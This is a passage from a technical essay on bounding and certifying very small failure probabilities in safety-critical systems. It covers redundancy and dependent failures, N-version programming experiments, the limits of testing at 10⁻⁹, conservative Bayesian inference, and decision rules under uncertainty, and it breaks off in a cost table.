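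For rarer failures, Jin and Sun used problems small enough to calculate each candidate's failure probability exactly. In one with two inputs, using eight parts and both averages gave bounds of 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ and 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ around a true value of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. This is encouraging, but the bounds relied on information about the tail. The inputs followed normal curves cut off at five standard deviations, so the outermost part ran from 3.75 to 5 and contained only 0.009% of the probability. Jin and Sun calculated that figure from the true distribution, but an engineer would need about a million measurements to estimate it to within 10%.

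Their other example of a rare failure is a roof truss with eight uncertain inputs and a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷. They gave detailed facts for four inputs and only ranges for the rest. With two parts per detailed input and an average for each, the upper bound was 0.025. Using four parts without averages took the same amount of computation but gave 0.125, so here the averages tightened the bound more than a finer division did. The most detailed version gave an upper bound of 8.6 × 10⁻⁵, still about 170 times the true value, and the lower bound stayed at zero.

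The truss also shows that assumed ranges can exclude events far more likely than the failure being studied. Jin and Sun cut off each input's distribution at both ends, at points it would pass with a probability of one in a million per end. If the real inputs had no such cut-offs, at least one of the eight would fall outside its range with a probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, more than thirty times the failure probability they set out to bound. They do say that the results hold only relative to the chosen ranges. At a threshold of 10⁻⁹, an engineer who takes ranges from data or judgment has to show that the inputs fall outside them less than once in a billion uses, or the calculation proves nothing about real failures.

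### Which facts help at 10⁻⁹

Facts about typical values, such as the mean and standard deviation, can't by themselves certify a failure probability of 10⁻⁹. Neither can a small distance from a nominal model, if that distance allows large relative errors in the tail. When failure means exceeding a distant limit, assuming a single peak or a convex tail lowers the bound by a factor of two or three, which helps little if the bound must fall by a factor of a million.

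Jin and Sun observe that more information about regions where every input is safe, or every input fails, does not change the bounds. Measurements are therefore most valuable near the boundary between safety and failure, but few land there when the failure is very rare.

An enforced limit helps much more because it removes the tail instead of describing it. Independence can help almost as much when a response depends on hundreds of comparable inputs. The physical reasoning that Freudenthal recommended would also help if it limited relative errors in the tail.

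Engineers can sometimes avoid estimating the extreme tail by adding a safeguard. Suppose a part breaks only if the load exceeds 6.5 and a device that limits the load also fails. If the load would exceed 6.5 once in 100,000 uses and the device fails once in 10,000, ordinary testing can estimate both rates. If the two events are independent, the probability that the part breaks is 10⁻⁹, with no assumption about the shape of either tail. But if the engineer knows nothing about how the events are related, the probability could be as high as 10⁻⁵, because the device might fail in exactly the uses when the load is high.

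## When the probabilities of separate failures may be multiplied

Engineers calculate most very small failure probabilities the same way as for the part with the load limiter. They can't observe an event that happens once in a billion uses, so they estimate the larger probabilities of separate failures and multiply them. Multiplying is correct only if the failures are independent.

### Two channels

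Suppose a reactor has two protection channels, either of which can shut it down, and each has a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. If the two failures are independent, the system's probability of failure on demand is 10⁻⁸.

An engineer who knows nothing about how the channels are related can use only the Fréchet bounds, named after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For failures A and B with probabilities p and q,

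max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P[A and B] ≤ min(p, q)

The channels can't both fail more often than either one fails, which gives the upper bound. When p and q are small, the lower bound is zero, because the channels may never fail on the same demand. The system's failure probability is therefore anywhere from 0 to 10⁻⁴. No tighter bounds follow from p and q alone, and adding channels doesn't lower the upper bound, which would still be 10⁻⁴ with ten such channels.

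Dependence matters much less when any one failure is enough to cause harm:

max(p, q) ≤ P[A or B] ≤ min(1, p + q)

For the plant with 1,000 parts, adding up the failure probabilities gave 8 × 10⁻⁴. Assuming independence would lower that figure by only 0.04%.

### Common causes

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a shared cause, such as a loss of cooling air, that always disables both. The cause has a probability of 10⁻⁵, and each channel fails for its own reasons with probability 9 × 10⁻⁵. The probability that both fail is about

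10⁻⁵ + (9 × 10⁻⁵)² = 1.0008 × 10⁻⁵

This is a thousand times the figure for independent channels, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Even a shared cause responsible for one failure in 10,000 would double the figure for independent channels.

In the earlier fault tree for a cooling system, each of two pumps fails once in 100 demands. If the same share of these failures were common to all the pumps, the probability that cooling fails on a demand would rise from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to about 1.2 × 10⁻³. Adding a third pump would then cut the risk by about 7%, whereas it would roughly halve the risk if the pumps failed independently.

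Common causes can be hard to foresee. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Engineers can guard against some common causes by giving each channel its own housing, power supply and shielding. This separation doesn't protect against a design mistake, because identical channels all contain it. In *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini say they think complete independence rarely if ever occurs in practice.

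### Programs written separately

N-version programming is one response to design mistakes. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote. On the Airbus A310, two different programs control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs diverge. Cost has kept the technique rare, but language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports new experiments.

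*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why it is usually wrong to multiply programs' failure probabilities, even when the teams that write them never communicate. Let the difficulty θ(x) of an input x be the fraction of all the programs teams might write that would fail on x.

1. On a given input x, two separately written programs both fail with probability θ(x)².
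2. Over the operational profile, a single program fails with probability p, the average of θ(x).
3. Two programs fail together with probability equal to the average of θ(x)², which is p² + the variance of θ(x).

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes the other program more likely to fail too.

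In one invented example, 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the hardest inputs cause 10% of programs to fail. A single program fails with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴, averaged over inputs. Multiplying gives a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁸ that two programs both fail on the same input, but the correct average is 6 × 10⁻⁶. A majority vote needs 17 programs to bring its failure probability below 10⁻⁹, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent. If some inputs cause more than half of all programs to fail, adding programs makes the vote more likely to be wrong on those inputs.

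The formula gives an average over all the pairs of programs that teams might write. A particular pair may fail together less often than this average, or never if the two programs fail on different inputs. Teams can try to make such pairs more likely by using different methods. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to this case. The variance then becomes a covariance, which is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

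The model doesn't give an engineer a number to use. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that the result depends entirely on the variance, which is difficult to estimate.

### Twenty-seven programs

Knight and Leveson tested directly whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, using the same specification. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a well-tested reference program.

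Six of the programs never failed. The average failure rate was 0.0007, and the worst program failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the failures were independent, these individual rates would lead us to expect about 126 inputs on which two or more programs fail, but there were 1,255. We would also expect three or more programs to fail together about once in two million inputs, but this happened 704 times in one million. Eight programs failed on each of two inputs.

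The extra versions still helped. The published counts imply that a randomly chosen pair of programs failed together about 13 times in a million. That is 36 times as often as if their failures were independent, but only about a fiftieth as often as a single program failed.

The faults show how people who never spoke to each other could make related mistakes. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases at limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, overlooked one of the two angles at which they do. This oversight made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. For that fault, the joint failure rate therefore equaled the smaller of the two programs' failure rates, which is the upper Fréchet bound.

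Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied, and the programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. The result still drew years of criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and from three of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

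The critics argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had also tested the programs themselves, and that these programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The critics also thought the problem was too small to allow much diversity, because its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 in a later UCLA study. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less room to differ.

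Different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not show whether failures are independent. The UCLA study, which the critics cited as evidence that shared errors are rare, had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance, but it had not tested for independence.

Another objection was that Knight and Leveson counted a majority of wrong answers as a system failure even when the wrong answers differed, though a voter could detect the disagreement. This matters more when the system can enter a safe state after detecting an error. A Swedish railway system turns its signals red when its two programs disagree, so detecting an error is enough to keep trains safe. An aircraft that needs a continuous control signal may have no such state.

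The strongest reply came from a team led by Eckhardt that included one of the critics. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, they tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence. The programs failed on an average of 0.6% of inputs, and majority votes among three programs failed on an average of 0.02%, about twice what multiplication would give. In both experiments, when one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input roughly 1 or 2% of the time. If that share stayed at 1% for programs with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, two would fail together with probability 10⁻⁸, instead of the 10⁻¹² that multiplication would give.

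### Why experiments can't confirm independence

Nobody knows whether the share stays at 1%, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical experiment could find out. They consider three programs that run once a second and each fail with probability 10⁻⁶ per run. A majority vote fails if at least two programs are wrong in the same run. If the programs fail independently, the probability of this is 3 × 10⁻¹² per run, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour.

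Without independence, the hourly probability of failure is between 0 and about 1%. This upper bound can be halved because it counts every failure of any program, whereas the vote fails only when at least two programs fail on the same run. The best upper bound is therefore 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per run, or about 0.5% per hour. Assuming independence lowers this by a factor of 500,000.

Testing can't settle whether two programs fail independently. Suppose each fails once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true joint rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, a test lasting 100 years has only an 8% chance of revealing a joint failure. An engineer who saw none and concluded that the programs were independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 1,000.

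Measuring the dependence between failures by experiment takes about as much testing as confirming the reliability of the whole system. The vote fails whenever any two programs fail together, so the system can meet a threshold of 10⁻⁹ only if every pair's probability of failing together meets it too. Engineers could try to predict joint failures with a formula based on quantities that are easier to measure, but they would have to check the formula at the same tiny probabilities. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute independence in unreliable systems but never establish it in extremely reliable ones.

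This argument applies to hardware too. Butler and Finelli accept independence for electrically isolated processors, though they concede that nobody can prove or test it. But engineers can give physical reasons why wear in one isolated processor should not affect another. For software, Eckhardt and Lee's model gives a reason to expect dependent failures.

### Bounds with partial knowledge

Engineers often don't know the exact failure probabilities of a system's components. In *Failure Analysis of a Complex System Based on Partial Information About Subsystems*, Kreinovich, Jacob and colleagues calculate bounds on the system's failure probability from a range for each component. If another component failure can never make a failed system work again, the lower ends of the ranges give the smallest system failure probability and the upper ends give the largest. Suppose each of two protection channels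 fails with probability between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail is between 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ and 4 × 10⁻⁸. If independence isn't assumed, the range is 0 to 2 × 10⁻⁴.

Occasionally a further failure helps. A statistical check may miss one failed temperature sensor among many, but if all the sensors fail, the check detects the fault and the system switches to a backup. The extremes still lie at the ends of the ranges, but the engineer must try both ends for each component of this kind. Twenty such components would require about a million combinations.

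Kreinovich and colleagues assume independence in most of their work. They also explain that engineers can rarely measure dependence in aircraft because components fail so seldom that there is too little data even on single failures, let alone on two at once.

Engineers can still make use of partial knowledge about dependence. The probability that both channels fail is

P[A and B] = P[A] × P[B fails when A has failed]

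If two channels each fail with probability 10⁻⁴, and an analysis of shared causes shows that the second works at least 99% of the time when the first has failed, the probability that both fail is at most 10⁻⁶. The Fréchet bound, which allows for any dependence between the failures, is 10⁻⁴, and assuming independence would give 10⁻⁸.

Calculations with p-boxes can also leave the dependence open. In the load-and-strength example, suppose the engineer knows both normal distributions but not how load and strength are related. For any value t, a part can fail only if its strength is at most t or its load is at least t, so

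failure probability ≤ P[strength ≤ t] + P[load ≥ t]

The right-hand side is smallest when t is about 6.6, which gives a bound of 6 × 10⁻⁴ on the failure probability, compared with 8 × 10⁻⁷ under independence. The bound is optimal, because some arrangement of parts and loads reaches it. That arrangement matches the very weakest parts with loads just heavy enough to break them, and the heaviest loads with somewhat stronger parts. Perfect negative correlation, which always matches the weakest part with the heaviest load, gives a failure probability of only 3 × 10⁻⁴.

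Information about correlation would narrow the range. If load and strength are jointly normal with a correlation between −0.2 and 0.2, the failure probability is between about 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 5 × 10⁻⁶. But joint normality is a strong assumption about how often extreme loads and extreme weakness occur together, which ordinary data rarely show.

### What each approach has to assume

Worst-case analysis doesn't require failures to be independent, because it covers every combination of inputs in its set. But it gives no credit for a second channel if both channels can fail. Engineers who want that credit must limit how many simultaneous faults the analysis allows, as they do when they check that a system survives any single failure. That check covers a common cause only if someone lists it as one fault.

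Analysts usually assume independence throughout a probability estimate. Fault trees multiply component failure probabilities, and a simulation that draws load and strength separately treats them as independent, no matter how many draws it makes. Analysts can include dependence if they know its form, but a small error in that form can affect the estimate more than all the other terms do, as with the two channels.

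Dropping the assumption of independence raises some optimal bounds much more than others. The gun's bound rises only from 37.9% to 42.0%. But for the earlier total of 100 inputs, which has a mean of 50, Hoeffding's inequality limited the probability of reaching 70 to about 3 × 10⁻⁴ when the inputs were independent. If they may depend on one another in any way, the bound is 71%, because all 100 could equal 0.7 together in 71% of uses and zero in the rest.

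## What a record of tests without failure can show

Testing a whole system requires no assumption about how its parts fail together, because a joint failure shows up as a failure of the system. But a good system will probably pass every test, and the engineer then has to decide how much evidence of reliability a record without failures provides.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has a probability of failure on demand p and faces n independent test demands. It passes them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

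(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n independent tests without failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure probability is about 3/n. A system with a higher failure probability would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. By this rule, called the rule of three, 3,000 tests without failure give a limit of 10⁻³, and a limit of 10⁻⁹ takes three billion. A 99% limit replaces the 3 with 4.6, so it requires only about 50% more tests.

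Testing can support claims that the probability of failure per demand is below a threshold near 10⁻³. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The original requirement was a probability of at most 10⁻⁴, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported it. A review found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because the plant also had a simpler backup system. Regulators accepted the software on that basis, and later tests supported the 10⁻³ figure.

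If the system fails during such a test, engineers fix the fault and must decide how long the next test should be. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, point out that repeating the same test until the system passes is unsafe. A system with a failure probability of exactly 10⁻³ passes a 99% test about once in a hundred attempts, even if nobody repairs anything.

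Another stopping rule counts all the demands so far. With no failures, 4,602 demands give 99% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is below 10⁻³. One failure raises the required total to 6,635. A failure on the 1,000th demand therefore requires 5,635 more demands without failure, while a failure on the last demand of the original test requires only 2,033 more. These totals assume a flat prior, and the classical totals are larger by one. The rule doesn't allow for a repair that introduces a worse fault than the one it removes.

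### Testing for 10⁻⁹

Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight is 10⁻⁹. Its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours. With ten copies on test, the expected wait for the first failure is 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years. The ten copies would have to run without failure for about three times as long to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is no higher than 10⁻⁹.

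Tests that run faster than real time help if the system handles few inputs. If one test takes a tenth of a second, testing a flight-control system that reads ten inputs a second would take 1.14 million years on one computer, while testing a system that receives one input a day would take only 1.3 years. But engineers can't make a flight-control system read its inputs less often, and systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one. Someone also has to check whether every output is correct, which can take longer than running the program.

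### Reliability growth

Reliability growth models estimate a program's failure rate from the failures that occur during development. Programmers remove each fault as they find it, and the model fits a curve to the falling failure rate and extrapolates it to the current version.

Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth, and the fitted curve fell by a factor of about four with each repair. At ten inputs a second, the ten-hour flight requires a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The curve reaches that level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures assume that the curve keeps its shape far beyond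 the data.

The slowdown comes from the faults themselves, not from the particular model. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves the program less. In tests of one command-and-control system, the total running time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

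### What a failure-free period predicts

Littlewood and Strigini prefer to predict how long the system will keep working. Suppose it fails at a constant but unknown rate λ and has run for a time t₀ without failure. If the assessor starts with a flat prior on λ, the posterior density is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving a further time t, which is e^(−λt), gives

P[no failure for a further time t] = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

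The system therefore has an even chance of running for as long again as it already has. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours but only a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million. To have an even chance of surviving another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failure.

A more favourable prior improves the prediction, but most of the confidence then comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an assessor who wants to conclude, after a thousand hours of testing without failure, that the median time to failure is a million hours must essentially believe this before the test begins.

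Past projects provide only modest support for such a belief. If a company has used the same method for n products and all of them met their target, a flat prior on the method's success rate gives the next product a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting its own. After ten successes, this is 92%. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the company knows the earlier products met the target and that the next one is similar.

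Littlewood and Strigini still think that 10⁻⁹ per hour is a meaningful requirement. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flown for 30 years, that rate gives about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, assuming roughly 3,300 flight hours per aircraft each year. Since an aircraft has many critical systems, this is not too much to require of one of them. But the fleet would fly only about 10⁸ hours before it retired. Even if the system never failed in that time, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, thirty times the requirement.

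### Matching the operational profile

All these calculations assume that the tests follow the operational profile. The steel ball in the gun example perforates every plate thinner than about 2.35 mm. A million successes against such plates would not show how the gun performs against thicker ones.

If the mismatch is smaller, so that no input is more than c times as common in use as in the tests, the failure probability in use is at most c times that in the tests, and the 95% limit becomes 3c/n. If the tests leave out some inputs, the engineer must add the total probability of those inputs in use to the limit.

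Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers have no way to convert a reliability measured in one environment into a figure for another. For the reactor tests that Littlewood and Wright discuss, the operator had a simulator, and the parties agreed that it produced demands like those in real use. Treating the demands as independent was also reasonable because real shutdowns are usually far apart. They agreed too that they could recognise every failure. A checker that shares the program's mistake would pass the wrong answer every time.

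The risk over repeated uses can also depend on whether progress carries over from one use to the next. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that fails all ten test attempts at each of four steps in a dangerous task. With 97.5% confidence, its chance of completing the task stays at or below 1% for 169 attempts if each failure sends it back to the start, but for only 10 attempts if it keeps its progress.

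### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually have evidence about a system besides its test results. Its design may be very simple, or they may have proved parts of the program correct. A Bayesian can combine this evidence with the test results but needs a complete prior, which experts can rarely supply. Bishop and colleagues ask the expert for just one belief and then use the worst prior that agrees with it. Their method, now known as conservative Bayesian inference, is a form of robust Bayesian analysis.

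Suppose an expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is at most 5 × 10⁻⁴. Before any tests, the worst prior puts 99% of its weight at exactly 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 1% on a system that always fails, so the mean failure probability is about 0.0105. Fifty tests without failure lower the worst-case mean to 5.7 × 10⁻⁴, but no number of tests can bring it below 5 × 10⁻⁴, because the worst prior gives no weight to any lower value.

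An expert who thinks the system may have no faults can make a stronger claim. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues define a fault-free or "perfect" system as one that will never fail in its particular operating environment. Suppose the expert is 90% confident that the system is perfect, says nothing about the other 10%, and then sees 1,000 demands without failure.

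1. A fault-free system passes all 1,000 demands with certainty.
2. The worst prior puts the remaining 10% on a single failure probability z. A system with that value passes all the demands with probability (1 − z)¹⁰⁰⁰.
3. By Bayes' rule, the posterior mean failure probability is

   0.1 × z(1 − z)¹⁰⁰⁰ / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − z)¹⁰⁰⁰]

4. If z is large, the system would almost certainly have failed during the tests. If z is tiny, it will rarely fail in use. The mean is largest when z is about 0.00104, just above 1/1,000.
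5. At that value, a faulty system passes the tests 35% of the time, and the posterior mean is 3.9 × 10⁻⁵.

Bishop and colleagues list the same result, along with a posterior probability of 96.2% that the system is fault-free. For longer tests, the worst mean is about 0.039/n, so reaching 10⁻⁹ takes about 39 million demands. Reaching 10⁻⁹ under the rule of three takes three billion demands, though the rule gives a 95% limit instead of a mean. With only 50% prior confidence that the system is fault-free, the worst mean is 0.28/n, and the test must be seven times as long to reach the same mean.

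It can be hard to tell in advance which prior is pessimistic. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, consider an assessor who spreads the remaining 10% evenly over all failure probabilities from 0 to 1, and so expects a faulty system to fail half the time. After 1,000 demands without failure, this seemingly cautious prior gives a posterior mean of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, about 350 times lower than the worst case. The even spread puts only 0.1% of its weight on failure probabilities below 10⁻³, the ones that 1,000 tests are least able to rule out.

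The benefit of testing depends on which belief the expert states:

| Only belief stated | Worst mean after unlimited tests without failure |
| --- | --- |
| The mean failure probability is m | m |
| The failure probability is at most y, with some confidence | y |
| The system has some chance of being fault-free | 0 |

The first row comes from Strigini and Wright (2014), *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*. If the expert states only a mean failure probability, the worst prior puts all its probability on that mean, so no test result can change it.

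Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it easier to judge whether a simple, formally verified system is completely correct than to put a probability on a tiny failure rate. That seems plausible, but an easier judgement isn't necessarily an accurate one. Strigini and Povyakalo admit that good evidence about how often development methods produce fault-free software isn't widely available. Because nobody can be sure that earlier products had no faults, they suggest using a very small failure probability instead of zero. Rushby's *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposed experiments to check whether confidence in fault-freeness leads to sound predictions.

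One failure removes all belief that the system is fault-free. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, because engineers normally withdraw and reassess a critical system after such a failure. They also think the method could help a carmaker with a large fleet. If the maker is 50% confident that a safety system is fault-free and the fleet then has a year without failure, the chance of another such year is at least 83%, compared with 50% under Littlewood and Strigini's flat prior. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) apply a variant of the method to autonomous vehicles, for which road tests alone would require an infeasible number of miles.

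### Treating the mean as certain

A mean failure probability applies to one demand, but a safety system must usually survive many. Suppose the assessor's mean is q* and the system will face t demands. The simplest calculation treats q* as the true failure probability and gives a probability of (1 − q*)ᵗ of surviving all t demands.

Strigini and Wright prove that this is never too optimistic. For a system with failure probability q, the chance of survival is (1 − q)ᵗ, which is a convex function of q. The average of a convex function is at least its value at the average (Jensen's inequality), so

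average of (1 − q)ᵗ ≥ (1 − q*)ᵗ

For the same mean, uncertainty about q therefore improves the chance of survival. If q is exactly 10⁻⁴, the system survives 1,000 demands 90.5% of the time. Suppose another system has a 1% chance of being so bad that it fails on every demand, and otherwise never fails. Its mean is a hundred times worse, but it survives 1,000 demands 99% of the time, because all of its failures fall in the 1% of cases where it is bad and only the first failure affects survival. A survival estimate based on the mean does not overstate the chance of survival, but comparing means can rank two systems wrongly.

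Bishop and colleagues warn against putting their worst mean into this formula, because the prior that is worst for the mean isn't generally the worst for survival. The formula therefore doesn't give the exact worst case, but it errs on the safe side by understating the chance of survival. In the example with 90% confidence, every prior that agrees with the expert has a posterior mean of at most 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, so by Strigini and Wright's result the chance of surviving 10,000 further demands is at least 68%. Searching directly for the prior that is worst for survival raises this lower bound to 93%.

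The result doesn't extend to every system with several uncertain parts. Two protection channels from the same factory may both be good or both be bad, so multiplying their mean failure probabilities can understate the chance that both fail, just as it does for programs that tend to fail on the same inputs.

### Combining proof with tests

A proof can greatly reduce the number of tests if it covers most of the inputs. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, divide a program's inputs into a part on which a solver proves the program correct and a remaining region R. Let w be the probability that an input in use falls in R, and let p_R be the failure probability for inputs there. The overall failure probability is

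w × p_R

If n tests drawn from R produce no failures, p_R is at most about 3/n, so the overall limit is 3w/n. For a threshold of 10⁻⁹, the number of tests falls in proportion to w:

| Probability of the unproved region | Tests without failure |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (no proof) | 3 billion |
| 10⁻³ | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | None |

In one example, small inputs are much more common than large ones, and a fault can occur only for inputs of 50 or more. The solver proves in one step that all smaller inputs are safe. The remaining inputs have a total probability of 0.57%, and testing only those would reduce the number of tests from three billion to about 17 million.

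Ray and Thakkar also ran their method on 126 programs from a software-verification benchmark, with a budget of 2,000 runs per program. It found the exact failure probability for 59 of them, while sampling alone found none. But sampling alone gave a narrower interval in the median case, so the benefit depends on how much of a program the solver can handle. The benchmark programs had no operational profiles, and Ray and Thakkar assumed the same input distribution for all of them.

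Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof can also be wrong, because people and proof software make mistakes, and that even a correct proof covers only a model of the product. An engineer can account for this doubt by treating the proof as evidence that the program has no faults. If the engineer is 99.9% confident that the program never fails on the inputs the proof covers, conservative Bayesian inference requires about 370,000 failure-free tests of those inputs to bring their worst-case mean failure probability down to 10⁻⁹.

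The proof holds however often each input occurs, but the value of w depends on the input distribution. Ray and Thakkar take that distribution as known and leave the case of an estimated one to future work. Suppose the engineer has a record of N inputs from real use, none of which falls in the unproved region. By the rule of three, w is at most 3/N with 95% confidence. If n tests inside the region also produce no failures, then with at least 90% confidence

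failure probability ≤ (3/N) × (3/n)

About 95,000 recorded inputs and 95,000 tests would then be enough for a bound of 10⁻⁹. But the tests must follow the operational profile within the region, and a record with no inputs there contains no information about that profile. The rare inputs that fall in the region might all trigger the same fault, in which case p_R is 1. Unless the engineer has another reason to trust the distribution inside the region, the only bound left is 3/N, which requires three billion recorded inputs to reach 10⁻⁹.

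## How to decide when the bounds do not settle safety

Few projects can record three billion inputs, so an engineer may have to stop collecting data while the upper bound is still above the threshold. This doesn't show that the system is unsafe. The system is safe if U, the largest failure probability that fits the known facts, is at most the threshold ε. It is unsafe if L, the smallest such probability, is above ε. Otherwise, the known facts don't settle whether it is safe.

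For the gun, L is 0% and U is 37.9%, so the gun is safe at a threshold of 40% and undecided at 10%. For the magnesium plate made from a weak batch of alloy, L is 100%, so the plate is unsafe at every threshold below 100%.

Owhadi and colleagues prove that no other rule using the same facts does better than comparing L and U with ε. They count "safe" as an error if any combination in the set is unsafe, "unsafe" as an error if any is safe, and "cannot decide" as an error if all are safe or all are unsafe. The comparison avoids all these errors, except sometimes when L equals ε.

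### Choosing the next experiment

If the bounds don't settle whether a system is safe, an engineer can use the admissible set to choose the next measurement. Some combinations in the set are safe and others are unsafe. For each proposed measurement, a computer finds the range of results that the safe combinations could produce and the range that the unsafe ones could produce. A result that falls in only one of these ranges settles whether the system is safe, while a result in both leaves the question open.

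A result outside both ranges means at least one assumed fact is false. For example, the gun's formula gives a hole of at most 9.49 mm² for any permitted shot, so a hole of 10 mm² would show that the formula or one of the input ranges is wrong.

The most useful measurements are those whose two ranges barely overlap. Owhadi and colleagues work through one for the gun, the fraction of balls that travel at 2.45 km/s or faster, which is the upper half of the speed range. Their search gave these results:

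| Threshold ε | Fraction of fast balls if the gun is safe | Fraction of fast balls if the gun is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.900 |
| 0.2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.599 |

Even the slowest ball goes through a thin plate, so a safe gun can have any fraction of fast balls, and the measurement can never prove the gun unsafe. By these figures, it proves the gun safe at a threshold of 0.3 if 60% of the balls are fast, but at 0.1 only if more than 90% are. The stricter threshold makes the measurement less useful because a gun that fails on slightly more than a tenth of its shots now counts as unsafe, and almost all of that gun's balls can be fast.

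However, the reported unsafe ranges are too narrow, because the search for the gun's bound with a known median speed missed a case in which every ball travels at exactly 2.45 km/s and 30.5% of the shots fail. All of those balls are in the upper half of the range, so an unsafe gun can have a fraction of 1 at all three thresholds, and the measurement can't show whether the gun is safe.

Moving the dividing line to 2.51 km/s fixes the problem, since no permitted plate stops a ball faster than that. The failure probability is then at most the fraction of slower balls. At a threshold of 0.3, the gun is certainly safe if at least 70% of the balls are faster than 2.51 km/s. At a threshold of 0.1, the same guarantee requires at least 90%.

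Owhadi and colleagues also suggest a rule for engineers who mainly want to narrow the gap between L and U, which is to choose the experiment whose least informative result leaves the smallest gap. They considered measuring the mean or the variance of the gun's thickness, angle or speed. Taken literally, the rule can't choose between these six. Any of the measurements might return exactly the value that the worst distribution has, in which case that distribution still fits the facts and U stays at 37.9%. (L is always zero in this example.)

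After plotting the bound against every possible result, they chose to measure the variance of the thickness first, then its mean. This seems sensible, because the worst distribution needs plates of two very different thicknesses but only one speed and one angle. They add that a rough model of the inputs can help an engineer guess which results are likely. A poor model may lead to wasted experiments, but it can't make the bounds wrong because the bounds don't use it.

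### Three rules for choosing

Owhadi and Scovel mention that an assessor who cannot get another measurement in time, or at a reasonable price, could declare the system unsafe for lack of information. That can be a bad decision if the rejected system would have replaced something more dangerous.

Suppose the probability that a system fails during its service life is between 0 and 0.006, the threshold is 0.001, and a failure would cost $10 billion. The owner can approve the system as it is, spend $16 million on a safeguard that halves the failure probability, or pay $35 million for a replacement that almost never fails. The table gives the expected costs in millions of dollars.

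| Option | Cost if the probability is 0 | Cost if it is 0.006 | Average of the two | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | 0 | 60 | 30 | 25 |
| Add the safeguard | 16 | 46 | 31 | 16 |
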